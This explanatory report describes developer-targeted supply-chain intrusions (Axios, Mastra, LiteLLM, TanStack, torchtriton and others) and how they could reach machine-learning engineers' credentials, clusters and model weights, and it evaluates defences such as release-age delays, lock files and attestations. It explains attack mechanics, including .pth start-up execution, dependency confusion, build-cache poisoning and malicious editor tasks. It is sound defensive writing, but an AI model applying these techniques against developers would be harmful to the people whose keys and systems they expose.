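# How intrusions aimed at developers can reach machine-learning engineers, training clusters and model weights

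## How machine-learning engineers work and why intruders target developers

Machine-learning engineers write the code that trains, tests and runs AI models. They write it on a laptop or desktop (their workstation), but the heavy computation happens on a cluster, a group of networked servers with GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training. Training produces the model weights, a set of learned numbers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so the weights are among the most valuable files at a company that trains large models.

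An intruder who wants something from a machine-learning company, such as weights, money or computing time, can try to get in through the people who write its software. A developer-targeted intrusion is an attack that enters an organisation through a software developer's tools, code or machine. Whether the intruder can then reach a training cluster or the weights depends a good deal on engineers' ordinary working habits.

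### A working day

Suppose an engineer wants to try a method from a new research paper. She signs in to the company's systems in her browser, which keeps a session token, a record proving that she has logged in. Then she builds an environment, a folder with the versions of Python and its packages that the project needs. A package is a bundle of reusable code from a public index, such as PyPI for Python. She asks for perhaps ten packages by name, and the installer also fetches their dependencies, the other packages those ten need, which can easily come to several dozen more. Strangers wrote nearly all of this code, and some of it can run during installation. More of it runs when her own program imports it.

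Next she clones the paper's repository, which means she copies the researchers' code from a site such as GitHub. Copying the files runs little or no code. But research code rarely works on the first try, so she runs its setup script, opens its notebook and edits a few lines until an example finishes. She is again running outside code, and this time two graduate students may be the only people who have ever read it.

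The engineer in this example needs an existing model, so she downloads one from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The publisher requires users to accept a licence first, so the download tool sends her access token, which has been stored on her disk since she first entered it. Whether the model file can run code depends on its format. A safetensors file holds only numbers and their labels, but a file in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can call functions as it loads. Some models also come with Python files, which run if she allows it.

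By the afternoon the example works at a small scale and she moves to the cluster. She logs in from her laptop with an SSH key, a file used instead of a password. She submits a job to the scheduler, software such as Slurm that decides which user's job runs on which server. The job runs the same packages and borrowed code, now under her account on the cluster. It also needs its own credentials: a key for the cloud storage that holds the training data, and a token for the service that plots training progress. Many people put these credentials in the job script.

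In the evening she copies a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, to her laptop to inspect it. A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. She downloads the checkpoint with the same SSH key she used to submit the job.

Outside code ran at every step but the last, first on the laptop and then on the cluster. From the model download onwards, every connection to another machine used a credential already stored on disk, and she typed no password after the morning login.

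### What a program may do

Borrowed code puts an engineer's keys at risk because computers do not, by default, keep the two apart. Linux, macOS and Windows control access mainly by user. When a program tries to open a file, the system checks whether the user who started the program may open it, regardless of who wrote the program. The permissions on the engineer's SSH key keep out other ordinary users of her machine, but not a package she installed herself, because the package runs under her account.

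Malware therefore doesn't need to take over the whole machine. Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*, a security vendor's account of an attack in June 2026, says that without administrator rights, the malware could read most of a developer's credentials and set itself to restart at each login. It says developer machines often hold GitHub tokens, cloud profiles, SSH keys, configuration files for Kubernetes (another scheduler) and keys for language-model providers. Vectra AI's *Breaking down the axios supply chain incident* explains that once the malicious installer runs, it has the same access as the system it runs on and can use the credentials there without exploiting anything further.

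Some safeguards limit what a malicious program can steal. macOS asks the user before a program opens certain personal folders, and its keychain protects some passwords. A stolen SSH key with a passphrase is useless until someone guesses the passphrase, but many people unlock the key once in the morning and leave it with a background helper that their other programs can use to log in. An engineer can also run borrowed code in a container or a virtual machine to isolate it from the rest of the computer. Sharing her whole home folder with the container is convenient, but it gives that code access to the keys stored there.

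### How these intrusions differ from others

Ordinary phishing targets anyone with an inbox, usually to get a password or payment by having the victim enter information on a fake page. An attack on an internet-facing server, such as a company's website or remote-access gateway, doesn't require a victim to do anything. The intruder sends requests to the server, which accepts them from anywhere, and looks for a flaw or a weak password. Prompt patching and a firewall help defend against these attacks.

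In a developer-targeted intrusion, the engineer's own machine opens the connection, downloads the malicious package or repository and runs it, so a firewall that blocks incoming traffic doesn't stop it. These intrusions can overlap with phishing. Several in 2026 began with a friendly message and a video call, as a phishing attempt might. This report includes them because the victim then ran a program, and the intruder went after that person's keys and right to publish software.

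Intruders target developers because developers run strangers' code as part of the job, so one more unfamiliar program raises no alarm, and because their machines hold credentials for other systems. Some developers also publish packages. An intruder who takes over a publisher's account can put code on the machines of everyone who installs the next version.

News reports tend to conflate exposure, compromise and reach. Suppose an engineer keeps an unprotected cluster key on her laptop and always installs the newest version of every package. Both habits are exposures because each would let an intruder get in or go further, even if no intruder ever takes advantage of it. If she installs a malicious package and its code runs, that is a compromise. The intruder's reach is everything he can then read, change or log in to from her laptop with what he finds on it, whether or not he does so. If the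 key opens an account that can read only her own job files, his reach on the cluster is limited to those files. If the account can read the folder where the whole team keeps its checkpoints, his reach includes the model weights.

### The groups behind the attacks

Financially motivated groups such as TeamPCP steal credentials in bulk. They add malicious code to a tool that many developers use, collect any keys and tokens they find on the machines that install it, and work out afterwards which ones are valuable.

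North Korean groups also want money, mostly cryptocurrency, and they put more work into each victim. A common method is to pose as recruiters and infect candidates' devices through a technical interview or assignment. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Freelance tech pros beware*, security agencies in Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany warned in September 2026 about a group known as WaterPlum or Contagious Interview, which uses this method on social media, job sites and freelance marketplaces. The agencies counted at least 30,000 infected devices in more than 100 countries, funds or account credentials stolen from over 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets, and takings of $10.7 million. That is at most about $360 per infected device. An operation that earns so little per device depends on infecting many of them, including many whose owners have no cryptocurrency but do have other things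 worth stealing.

Elastic Security Labs, the research arm of a software company, encountered the same group when the group posted a fake job with a "coding challenge" in the company's community Slack workspace. Anyone who ran the project received four programs: one that stole browser passwords and wallets, one that stole files, one that monitored the clipboard, and a remote access trojan, which lets its operator control the machine from a distance. *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a separate and probably North Korean group, UNK_DeadDrop, that used the same kind of lure. Such a test closely resembles a machine-learning engineer's normal work, which includes cloning unfamiliar repositories, installing what they need and running them.

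Intruders can also reach developers who aren't looking for a job. In November 2026 The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* reported on a campaign that planted malicious code in existing repositories. In 375 repositories, the security firm SafeDep found one of the campaign's loaders, a small program that fetches and starts the main malware. This loader was written in Python, the main language of machine learning, whereas the two best-documented North Korean package attacks of the year came through JavaScript packages.

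### Axios and Mastra

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. Microsoft (2026), in its analysis of the compromise, put its downloads at over 70 million a week; Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* gives over 300 million. Either figure makes the library's lead maintainer a valuable target for intruders.

The maintainer published his account of the attack, and Solar Designer (2026) copied its main passages to a security mailing list in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with that company's branding. Its channels were full of plausible posts, and it had profiles of the company's supposed staff and of other open-source maintainers. A Microsoft Teams meeting followed, apparently with several people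 in it. There he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He installed what he took to be part of Teams, but it was a remote access trojan that gave the intruders his credentials for npm, the public index of JavaScript packages.

On 30 March 2026 the intruders published a harmless package named plain-crypto-js, to give the name a history. At 00:21 UTC on 31 March they released Axios 1.14.1, which listed a new, malicious version of that package as a dependency. About forty minutes later they released version 0.30.4, from an older line of Axios, with the same dependency. When users filed public warnings, the intruders used the maintainer's account to delete them. Another contributor noticed the deletions and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15 UTC, just under three hours after the first release.

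Microsoft found that the intruders had left Axios's own code unchanged and added a dependency only to run a script during installation. The script downloaded a trojan built for macOS, Windows or Linux. The installer then deleted its script and replaced the description file that had triggered it with a clean-looking one, so someone inspecting the folder later could miss the attack. Microsoft attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet, its name for a North Korean state group that has been active since at least March 2020 and mainly aims to steal cryptocurrency. Techzine attributes it to UNC1069, a label other security companies use for overlapping activity, so the two attributions agree. OpenAI was among the companies that had to respond.

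The attack on Mastra came eleven weeks later. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* describes Mastra as an open-source framework for building AI agents in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript. According to Mastra's incident report, as relayed by Penligent, a current employee received a LinkedIn message from an account that intruders had already taken over, joined a call and clicked a link. The intruders obtained a publishing token. Mastra required a second login factor from everyone who could publish, but its package settings let a token skip that check until the company fixed this after the attack.

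The timeline in Microsoft's (2026) analysis of the Mastra compromise closely follows the Axios pattern. At 07:05 UTC on 16 June, the intruders published easy-day-js, an imitation of a popular date library that at first contained nothing harmful. At 01:01 UTC on 17 June, they added a script that runs on installation. About twenty minutes later, they began releasing new versions of more than 140 Mastra packages, each with easy-day-js as an added dependency. Mastra counted 116; the totals differ depending on what is counted. Mastra's public source code never changed, so a reviewer who read only that code would have found nothing wrong. Mastra says it withdrew the malicious versions or marked them as unsafe within about six hours.

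Microsoft attributes this attack to Sapphire Sleet as well, with high confidence, because servers and methods match the group's earlier work. The two analyses show that both attacks left a file called system.bat and a startup entry named MicrosoftUpdate on Windows. The Mastra analysis places the Axios attack in April, but the maintainer's timeline and Microsoft's own earlier analysis put it on 31 March.

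The Axios attack was almost certainly not aimed at AI developers. Web projects of every kind use Axios, and a machine-learning engineer would meet it mainly as a dependency of some command-line tool or web demo. The Mastra attack is harder to judge, since people who install an agent framework are AI developers more or less by definition. However, Microsoft found that the malware checked browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions, copied the browsing history and listed the installed applications and running processes. Model files and keys for AI services do not appear among the things it collected. According to Penligent, Mastra also linked the LinkedIn approach to attempts on the maintainers of other prominent TypeScript projects, which suggests that the intruders chose targets by how widely people install their packages. Mastra's users mostly build applications on models that someone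 else trained, so few of them are likely to keep a key to a training cluster.

The intruders could have taken more than the items on the collection list. The program stayed on the machine, contacted its operators at intervals and ran whatever they sent. On some machines, the operators then installed a second backdoor and worked by hand. An operator who saw signs of a training cluster in the list of running processes could have searched for the key to it. Microsoft therefore advised victims to replace every credential, token and API key that may have been on an affected system, whether or not the malware was built to collect it.

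## Installing packages with pip and conda

The Axios and Mastra attacks reached their victims through npm. Machine-learning engineers install most of their packages from PyPI, using pip or uv, a newer and faster tool. Many also use conda, a package manager that supplies software not written in Python, such as GPU libraries. A malicious package can do harm only once its code runs, which can happen during installation, when a program imports the package, or whenever Python starts.

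### When a package's code runs

PyPI distributes packages as wheels and source distributions. A wheel is already built, so pip only unpacks it. To install a source distribution, pip has to build it on the engineer's machine, which means running the project's own build script. pip uses a compatible wheel when it finds one, and it can be set to install only wheels. Machine-learning engineers often can't use that setting, because some packages that compile GPU code against a particular version of PyTorch, such as flash-attn, may be available only as source.

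npm packages can carry install scripts too, which is how the Axios and Mastra malware ran. npm's owner, GitHub (2026), is switching these scripts off by default in npm 12, because intruders use them to run malware without waiting for anyone to use the package.

Malicious code can also run later, when a program imports the package, because Python then runs the package's `__init__.py` file. In May 2026 intruders published a bad version of mistralai, the Python library for Mistral's models, that worked this way. LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a single format for calling over 100 language models, was not affected. LiteLLM (2026) explained that its code contacts Mistral over the web and never imports mistralai, so it would not have run the malware.

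Python's start-up is the least familiar of the three. Each time Python starts, it reads every file ending in .pth in the folder where installed packages live. These files normally list more folders to search for packages, but Python also runs certain lines in them as code. A package can therefore use a .pth file to run code whenever anyone starts Python in that environment. Suppose an engineer installs a library with a malicious .pth file, tries it for an afternoon and forgets about it. When she starts a training script a week later, the malware runs before the script's first line, even if the script never mentions the library. Editors and notebooks also start Python in the background, so the malware may run without her typing a command.

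Python reads only the package folders of the environment it starts in. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz of an attack that used this method, is therefore slightly too broad in describing the code as running whenever anyone invokes Python on the system. An engineer who keeps one environment per project limits which programs trigger the malware, but not what it can steal, because it still runs under her account.

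### How the installer chooses a version

For each package and dependency, the installer picks the newest version allowed. A requirement such as "1.80 or later" sets a minimum version but no maximum, so it allows a version that an intruder uploaded five minutes ago.

PyTorch publishes builds for particular GPU software on its own index, and companies keep internal packages on private ones. When an engineer adds such an index, pip compares the versions on all the indexes and installs the highest. If a package name exists only on the private index, anyone can register it on PyPI with a higher version number, and pip will install that package instead. This attack is called dependency confusion. uv is safer by default because it stops at the first index that has the name.

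Conda packages arrive prebuilt, so the engineer's machine runs no build script, but a package may include scripts that conda runs after installing the files or each time the user activates the environment. Conda's indexes, called channels, have an order of priority. In strict mode, conda ignores a package in a lower-priority channel if a higher-priority channel has a package with the same name. This prevents dependency confusion as long as the private channel ranks above the public one.

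Conda users also tend to get new versions later. On conda-forge, the largest community channel, a bot usually proposes each new release and a volunteer merges it, often hours or days after the release appeared on PyPI. A malicious version that PyPI removes within two hours may never reach conda-forge. This process was not designed as a security check, though, and the volunteer is not expected to read all the upstream code.

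Most conda users also run pip, because many machine-learning packages are only on PyPI. PyTorch stopped publishing to its own conda channel after version 2.5, in 2024. Code that pip installs in a conda environment, including code in .pth files, runs as it would in any other Python environment.

### torchtriton and Ultralytics

Dependency confusion affected PyTorch in December 2022. Its nightly builds, the daily previews of the next version, needed a package called torchtriton that existed only on PyTorch's own index. Someone registered the same name on PyPI, and from 25 to 30 December pip installed the fake package on Linux machines. When a user imported Triton, a tool for writing GPU code, the package ran a malicious program that sent out SSH keys and files from the user's home folder. The intruder needed only a free PyPI account, not publishing rights at PyTorch.

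An intruder attacked Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO image-recognition models, in December 2024, and PyPI published an analysis the following week. The project used GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds and tests, in a way that let outsiders run commands by proposing a change. The intruder used this to plant altered files in a cache that the release build later reused, and the project's own pipeline then published a release containing a cryptocurrency miner. The first bad version stayed up for about half a day. More bad versions followed days later, uploaded with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

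### LiteLLM, March 2026

TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. The group had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's automated builds ran it. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), this exposed an API token that allowed uploads to PyPI. On 24 March the intruders used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's public repository.

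Both versions collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. In 1.82.7 the code ran only when someone started or imported LiteLLM's proxy server, so a developer who used only the rest of the library was safe. In 1.82.8 the intruders added a .pth file. PyPI describes the malware as running on install, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* likewise counts every pip install of 1.82.8 as a machine where it ran. Python reads .pth files only when it starts, so the code actually runs at the next start after the file is installed. This makes little practical difference, because that start may be a helper process that pip launches a second later or the engineer's next command.

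FutureSearch, an AI research company, found the attack because one of its engineers was a victim. The engineer's Cursor editor had a plug-in that depended on LiteLLM. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload, the editor restarted the plug-in, and uv fetched 77 packages to run it, including LiteLLM 1.82.8. The engineer's own project was locked to a much older version and was unaffected. The engineer had reason to investigate only because the malware froze the laptop. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) traces the freeze to a bug in the malware. Its .pth file started a new copy of Python, which read the same file and started another, until there were about 11,000 processes.

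Published accounts disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, ending at 11:25, and counts 46,996 downloads. Wiz gives a window from about 8:30 to 11:25. PyPI, which hosted and quarantined the files, gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

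PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is the right one, and the best support for it is the engineer's timed investigation in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026). At 11:58, 33 minutes after the supposed quarantine, the engineer downloaded 1.82.8 from PyPI into an isolated container and found the malicious file inside. The engineer emailed PyPI's security team at about the same minute. PyPI puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is exactly 11:58 for an upload at 10:39. Adding the full 2 hours 32 minutes to 10:39 puts the quarantine at about 13:11. Wiz's starting time of 8:30 doesn't fit, because a window of that length would have closed before the engineer's laptop froze.

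The two download counts are compatible because they cover different periods. FutureSearch's smaller count covers only 46 minutes of the attack, at about 1,000 downloads a minute, while PyPI's covers the whole attack, at about 780 a minute. Neither is a count of victims, because one automated build system can download the same file hundreds of times.

People and machines normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. PyPI calculated from its logs that the malicious versions took 40% to 50% of that traffic, which is roughly the share of installs that accepted the newest version. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency. Of these, 88% had requirements that allowed the malicious versions, mostly because they set a minimum version but no maximum.

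### PyTorch Lightning and TanStack

PyTorch Lightning organises the code that trains a model, so its users are much more likely than LiteLLM's to have accounts on a training cluster. Intruders published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, on 30 April 2026. *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the copy of the developer's advisory in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes code consistent with credential theft and tells users to replace every key and token on the affected machine. When the advisory was last updated, on 12 May, the developer was still investigating how the intruders had got in. The advisory doesn't state how long the versions were available or how many times they were downloaded. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site and so a weak source, reports that the code ran on import and that the maintainers quarantined the versions within 42 minutes.

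TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web interfaces. A machine-learning engineer would use it in a demo or a dashboard but rarely in training code. The attack on it matters here because the intruder did not steal a password or stored token, and the same campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages, including two on PyPI.

Seven weeks after the LiteLLM attack, an intruder got past TanStack's trusted publishing, an arrangement in which the package index accepts uploads only from a named build workflow. The workflow gets a token that lasts for minutes, so there is no long-lived credential to steal. PyPI recommends trusted publishing, and FutureSearch argued that it would have prevented the LiteLLM attack.

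TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes how the attack happened. On the morning of 11 May, an outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated check built the proposed code to measure the size of the resulting program, using a cache of downloaded packages shared with the official release build. The outsider's code left altered packages in the cache, and the outsider then closed the proposal. Almost eight hours later, the maintainers merged two ordinary changes. The release workflow restored the cache, and the altered packages took the publishing token from the build machine's memory. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official advisory, lists 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, published between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. These versions ran during installation, stole credentials and tried to infect any other packages the victim maintained.

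An outside researcher posted a full description at about 19:50. TanStack then found it couldn't withdraw most of the files, because npm doesn't let a publisher remove a package that others depend on. The files stayed installable for hours while TanStack waited for npm's staff. TanStack did not know how many people had downloaded them. It also admits it was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests and made both release runs visibly fail, since a more careful intruder could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

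None of the steps was new. The Ultralytics intruder had poisoned a build cache 17 months earlier. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces another chain of attacks, which ended in the popular build tool tj-actions, to automated checks that ran strangers' code with the project's own privileges. TanStack's intruder reused the tj-actions script for reading the token out of memory. In June 2026 GitHub changed two defaults, so that its standard tool for fetching code no longer fetches strangers' code in the riskiest kinds of check, and less trusted runs can no longer write to the shared cache.

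### The odds for one team

All of these numbers count downloads worldwide. The following example uses invented inputs to show what they mean for a single organisation. A team of 100 people makes 300 fresh installs a day across laptops, automated builds and cluster jobs. A tenth of those installs pull the newest version of a particular package, and they are spread evenly over 24 hours. A malicious version of the package stays up for two hours.

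The team then installs the package 30 times a day, so it should expect 30 × 2/24 = 2.5 bad installs in two hours. If the installs are independent, the chance of none is e^(−2.5), about 8%, and the chance of at least one is about 92%. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected bad installs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Bad version up for 2 hours | 2.5 | 92% |
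| Up for 46 minutes, FutureSearch's figure for LiteLLM | 0.96 | 62% |
| Up for 2 hours 32 minutes, PyPI's figure for LiteLLM | 3.2 | 96% |
| Up for 2 hours, half the installs locked to an older version | 1.25 | 71% |
| Up for 2 hours, three-day delay on 95% of installs | 0.125 | 12% |
| Up for 2 hours, three-day delay on every install | 0 | 0% |

Real installs cluster in time. If all 300 fall within an eight-hour working day and so does the attack, the team should expect 7.5 bad installs and is very unlikely to have none. If the attack comes at night, only automated jobs are at risk. The LiteLLM versions appeared at 3:39 a.m. in California, which was late morning in most of Europe, so two teams with identical habits could have faced very different risks.

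### Release-age delays

The last two rows show the effect of a release-age delay, a setting that blocks any version published less than a chosen time ago. With a three-day delay, a version that PyPI removes after two hours never becomes eligible for installation. If every installer applies the setting, the expected number of bad installs falls from 2.5 to zero. uv has such a setting, exclude-newer, and PyPI announced that pip 26.1 would accept a number of days in its equivalent, uploaded-prior-to.

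A three-day delay would have stopped most of the attacks described so far. The malicious Axios versions stayed up for just under three hours and Mastra's for about six. PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine telnyx, a second Python package compromised in the same campaign as LiteLLM. The exception is torchtriton, which stayed up for about five days, so the delay would have protected people for the first three days and let the package in for the last two. A delay helps only if someone finds the malware before the delay ends.

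Even if everyone waited three days to install a new release, researchers would still scan it during that time. PyPI works with researchers who routinely scan new uploads, and reports from people it trusts triggered the automatic quarantine of telnyx. An outside researcher identified the malicious files in the TanStack attack within half an hour. LiteLLM's malware was discovered because a victim's laptop froze, and if everyone had waited three days, there would have been no victim to notice it. Scanners might have taken longer to find it, but probably not three days longer, since the .pth file was large, obfuscated and absent from the public repository.

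The more serious drawback is that a delay holds back security fixes along with malicious releases. Once a fix is public, anyone can study it to learn what the flaw was. Three days is a long time to leave a known flaw in a server that faces the internet, though much easier to accept for a plotting library on a laptop. PyPI advises combining the delay with a scanner that looks for known flaws and lifting it for the fixes that matter. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026 but still proposes security updates at once. An intruder can't easily exploit that exception by calling a malicious release a security fix, because Dependabot relies on published advisories rather than the publisher's description of the release.

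The delay usually fails because it doesn't cover every install. An engineer who sets it in one project leaves every other install on her machine unprotected. In the FutureSearch case, uv ran on behalf of an editor plug-in, so a delay set in the engineer's project would not have stopped the infection, but one in uv's machine-wide settings would have. In the table, the risk rises back to 12% if 5% of installs escape the delay.

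### Pinning and private mirrors

Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install. A lock file pins every package in a project, including dependencies, and records a hash for each one, which is a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If a downloaded file doesn't match its hash, the installer stops. The output of `pip freeze`, which many researchers share with their code, isn't a lock file in this sense because it lists versions without hashes.

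The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing Python dependencies* says that hashes would not have caught the LiteLLM attack, since the malicious version was a legitimate PyPI upload. This is true of hashes but misleading about lock files, because a team with an older lock file would have kept installing the older version, as users of LiteLLM's official Docker image did. A team that created or refreshed its lock file during those two and a half hours would have recorded the malicious file's hash and then installed that file everywhere. A hash check would have stopped torchtriton, because the impostor's contents couldn't match a hash taken from PyTorch's copy.

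A more serious objection is that pinning protects only the packages somebody has pinned. The FutureSearch engineer's project was pinned, but the malware got in through a tool that nobody thinks of as part of the project. A library's lock file also doesn't apply to its users, so a fresh install of the library can pull in any version its looser requirements allow. Research makes this worse, because an engineer who tries a new paper each week builds a new environment each week, and there is no lock file yet on the first install. Teams also have to update their pinned packages eventually, and they are exposed when they do unless they also have a release-age delay.

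A private mirror is a company server that keeps copies of packages, and engineers install from it instead of from PyPI. But many mirrors fetch a package the first time someone requests it. Such a mirror would have delivered the malicious LiteLLM 1.82.8 as promptly as PyPI did, and could have kept delivering it after PyPI removed the file. FutureSearch warned of the same danger in the caches that pip and uv keep on each machine, and told victims to empty them to avoid reinstalling the malware.

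A mirror is much more useful when it filters the packages it passes on. Cloudsmith's *TanStack npm packages compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud attack* describes a mirror that holds back every new version for a set period. Cloudsmith sells this product, but the reasoning is sound, because one setting covers laptops, build servers and the cluster, including editor plug-ins that nobody remembered to configure. The mirror's logs also show which machines fetched a bad version. For this to work, the company has to block direct access to PyPI, and engineers will ask for exceptions, starting with PyTorch's own index. The company must also make the mirror pip's only index. If the mirror is an extra index alongside PyPI, pip chooses from both, which exposes the company's internal package names to dependency confusion.

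### Provenance attestations

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the build process and source code that produced a package. Attestations are useful for exposing impostors. For example, whoever registered torchtriton on PyPI could not have produced an attestation that traced the package to PyTorch's repository. Attestations would also have helped with LiteLLM in March, if LiteLLM had published them and users had required them, because the intruders uploaded their files directly, without an official build.

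The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations because the intruder's code ran inside TanStack's real release workflow and used its real identity. These signed records correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and main branch, so a user who checked all three would have found nothing wrong. Some reports concluded that the packages had met Build Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used standard for build security. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), published by the SLSA project, disputes this. npm's attestations reach Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires that one build can't alter the cache another build uses, and that code inside a build can't reach the signing credentials. TanStack's build setup met neither requirement, and SLSA argues that a Level 3 service would have blocked the attack.

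The SLSA project has an interest in making this argument, but it holds for this attack, which depended on the poisoned cache. It doesn't hold when an intruder gets malicious code into the source itself, because even a perfectly isolated build will package that code and sign an accurate record of doing so. The project acknowledges this and suggests further checks, such as proof that someone reviewed each change. Another check is independent rebuilding, in which a second party builds the same source on its own machines and compares the results. The altered TanStack packages would not have matched a rebuild from their source.

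A simpler check would also have caught TanStack's intruder. Both malicious releases came from workflow runs that failed, and a failed run should not publish anything. SLSA estimates that an alert on failed runs that publish packages would have exposed the attack within minutes, but standard attestation verifiers don't check whether the run succeeded. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after March, but in October 2026 its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version.

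## Running downloaded repositories and notebooks

An engineer who clones a researcher's repository and runs it lacks two protections available for packages. PyPI can quarantine a malicious package for everyone at once, and an installer can refuse versions that are too new. Cloned code goes straight from its author to the engineer's machine, and she often wants it because it is new.

### Why engineers run code they haven't read

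Researchers who propose a new training method have to show that it beats older methods, known as baselines. Rewriting five baselines from their published descriptions could take weeks, and a reviewer might suspect that the rewritten versions were worse than the originals, so researchers run the original code. Someone trying to reproduce a result has even less choice, because papers leave out details found only in the code. When a company releases a new model, many people try it the same day, before anyone outside the company has had time to check the files.

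Some engineers read a repository's code before running it, but they probably read the model and the training loop, because those parts interest them. An intruder would rather put malicious code in an installation script or an editor settings file, which people seldom open.

### What can run before the main program

Cloning a Git repository normally runs none of its code, because Git doesn't copy hooks (the scripts it runs at events such as a commit), but the next few steps after cloning can run that code.

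| Part of the repository | When its code can run |
|---|---|
| `setup.py` or another build script | When the engineer installs the repository as a package |
| `requirements.txt` or `environment.yml` | While pip or conda installs the packages on the list, and whenever they are used |
| `install.sh`, a Makefile or a download script | When the engineer follows the instructions in the README |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | When she opens the folder in the VS Code editor and trusts it |
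| `.vscode/settings.json` | When the trusted editor starts a program that the settings name, such as a code checker |
| `.env` and similar files | When a terminal configured to read them enters the folder |
| `conftest.py` | When she starts the tests, before the first test runs |

In research code, `requirements.txt` often includes lines that point to another GitHub repository instead of a package on PyPI. A release-age delay doesn't cover these lines, because it is based on when a file was uploaded to a package index. The file can also add a second package index, which makes dependency confusion possible.

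Scanning an untrusted repository as a precaution can itself run code from it. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust*, the documentation for a commercial code scanner, warns that this can happen when the scanner calls pip or another package manager to work out a project's dependencies.

Abuse of editor tasks is better documented than abuse of any other entry in the table. A task is a command that a project stores for VS Code to run, and the project can set it to run when someone opens the folder. Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* describes a North Korea-aligned group that puts such tasks in the repositories for its fake job interviews. If the candidate opens the folder and accepts the editor's trust prompt, a task downloads a backdoor or starts one disguised as a font or image file. Xhaflaire's *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual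 Studio Code* (2026) reported further abuse of VS Code in the Contagious Interview campaign in January.

The tasks also spread without further effort from the group. File browsers usually hide the `.vscode` folder, so a victim who reuses the project may commit the malicious task to their own repository, which colleagues then clone. Trend Micro scanned public code sites in late March 2026 and found 523 malicious task files.

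It also found more than 750 repositories with malicious JavaScript added to their source files, although some of these belonged to the group itself. In these attacks, the intruders already controlled a developer's machine. They changed the developer's latest commit but kept its author, date and message, so the project's history looked untouched. This JavaScript runs when someone uses the project's web build tools, so it is a smaller danger in a repository written only in Python, whereas editor tasks work in a project of any language.

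VS Code now opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode, which blocks tasks, terminals, debugging and AI agents, and ignores project settings that could start a program. This protects an engineer while she reads the code. But she cloned the repository to run it, and running it from the editor requires a terminal or a debugger, so she will probably trust the folder within minutes. That trust also covers any files that a later update adds.

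A well-known name is weak evidence that a repository is safe. Trend Micro found infected repositories at DataStax, a database company, and at Neutralinojs, an open-source project with 8,400 stars on GitHub. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* documentation suggests that repositories from well-known organisations are usually safe to trust. Its suggestion to keep unfamiliar repositories in a separate folder, and never trust that folder as a whole, is better. If an engineer has instead trusted the parent folder that holds all her projects, every new clone inside it starts out trusted.

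### Notebooks

A notebook is a document that mixes text, blocks of code called cells, and the output from each cell's last run. Jupyter, the standard software for notebooks, consists of a page in the browser and a server that runs the code, either on the engineer's laptop or on a remote machine.

Opening a notebook shows its contents without running any Python, but the saved output can contain HTML and JavaScript, which browsers run. A script inside the Jupyter page could send Python to the server to execute. Jupyter's security documentation therefore sets a rule that no code should run just because a user opened a notebook written by someone else. Jupyter removes scripts from saved output unless it has a record that the current user produced that output. marimo, a newer notebook program, has the same policy.

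The record is a signature that Jupyter computes from the notebook's contents and a secret key when the user runs the notebook and saves it. Jupyter stores the signature in a database on her machine. When she opens the notebook again, Jupyter repeats the calculation and looks for a match. She can also add a signature herself by choosing "Trust Notebook" from the menu.

Jupyter's notebook trust covers only HTML and JavaScript in the output, so the name is misleading. Python cells run only when an engineer runs them, whether or not she has trusted the notebook. If she runs every cell of a stranger's notebook and saves it, Jupyter will normally mark the notebook as trusted, because she generated all the output.

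Code in a notebook cell can do anything the engineer's account can do. A cell can also pass commands to the operating system, and many notebooks begin with one that installs packages, often without naming a version. The first cell of a Google DeepMind notebook installs several packages for users of Google's hosted service. According to a comment, everyone else can skip that cell, but choosing "Run All" runs it anyway.

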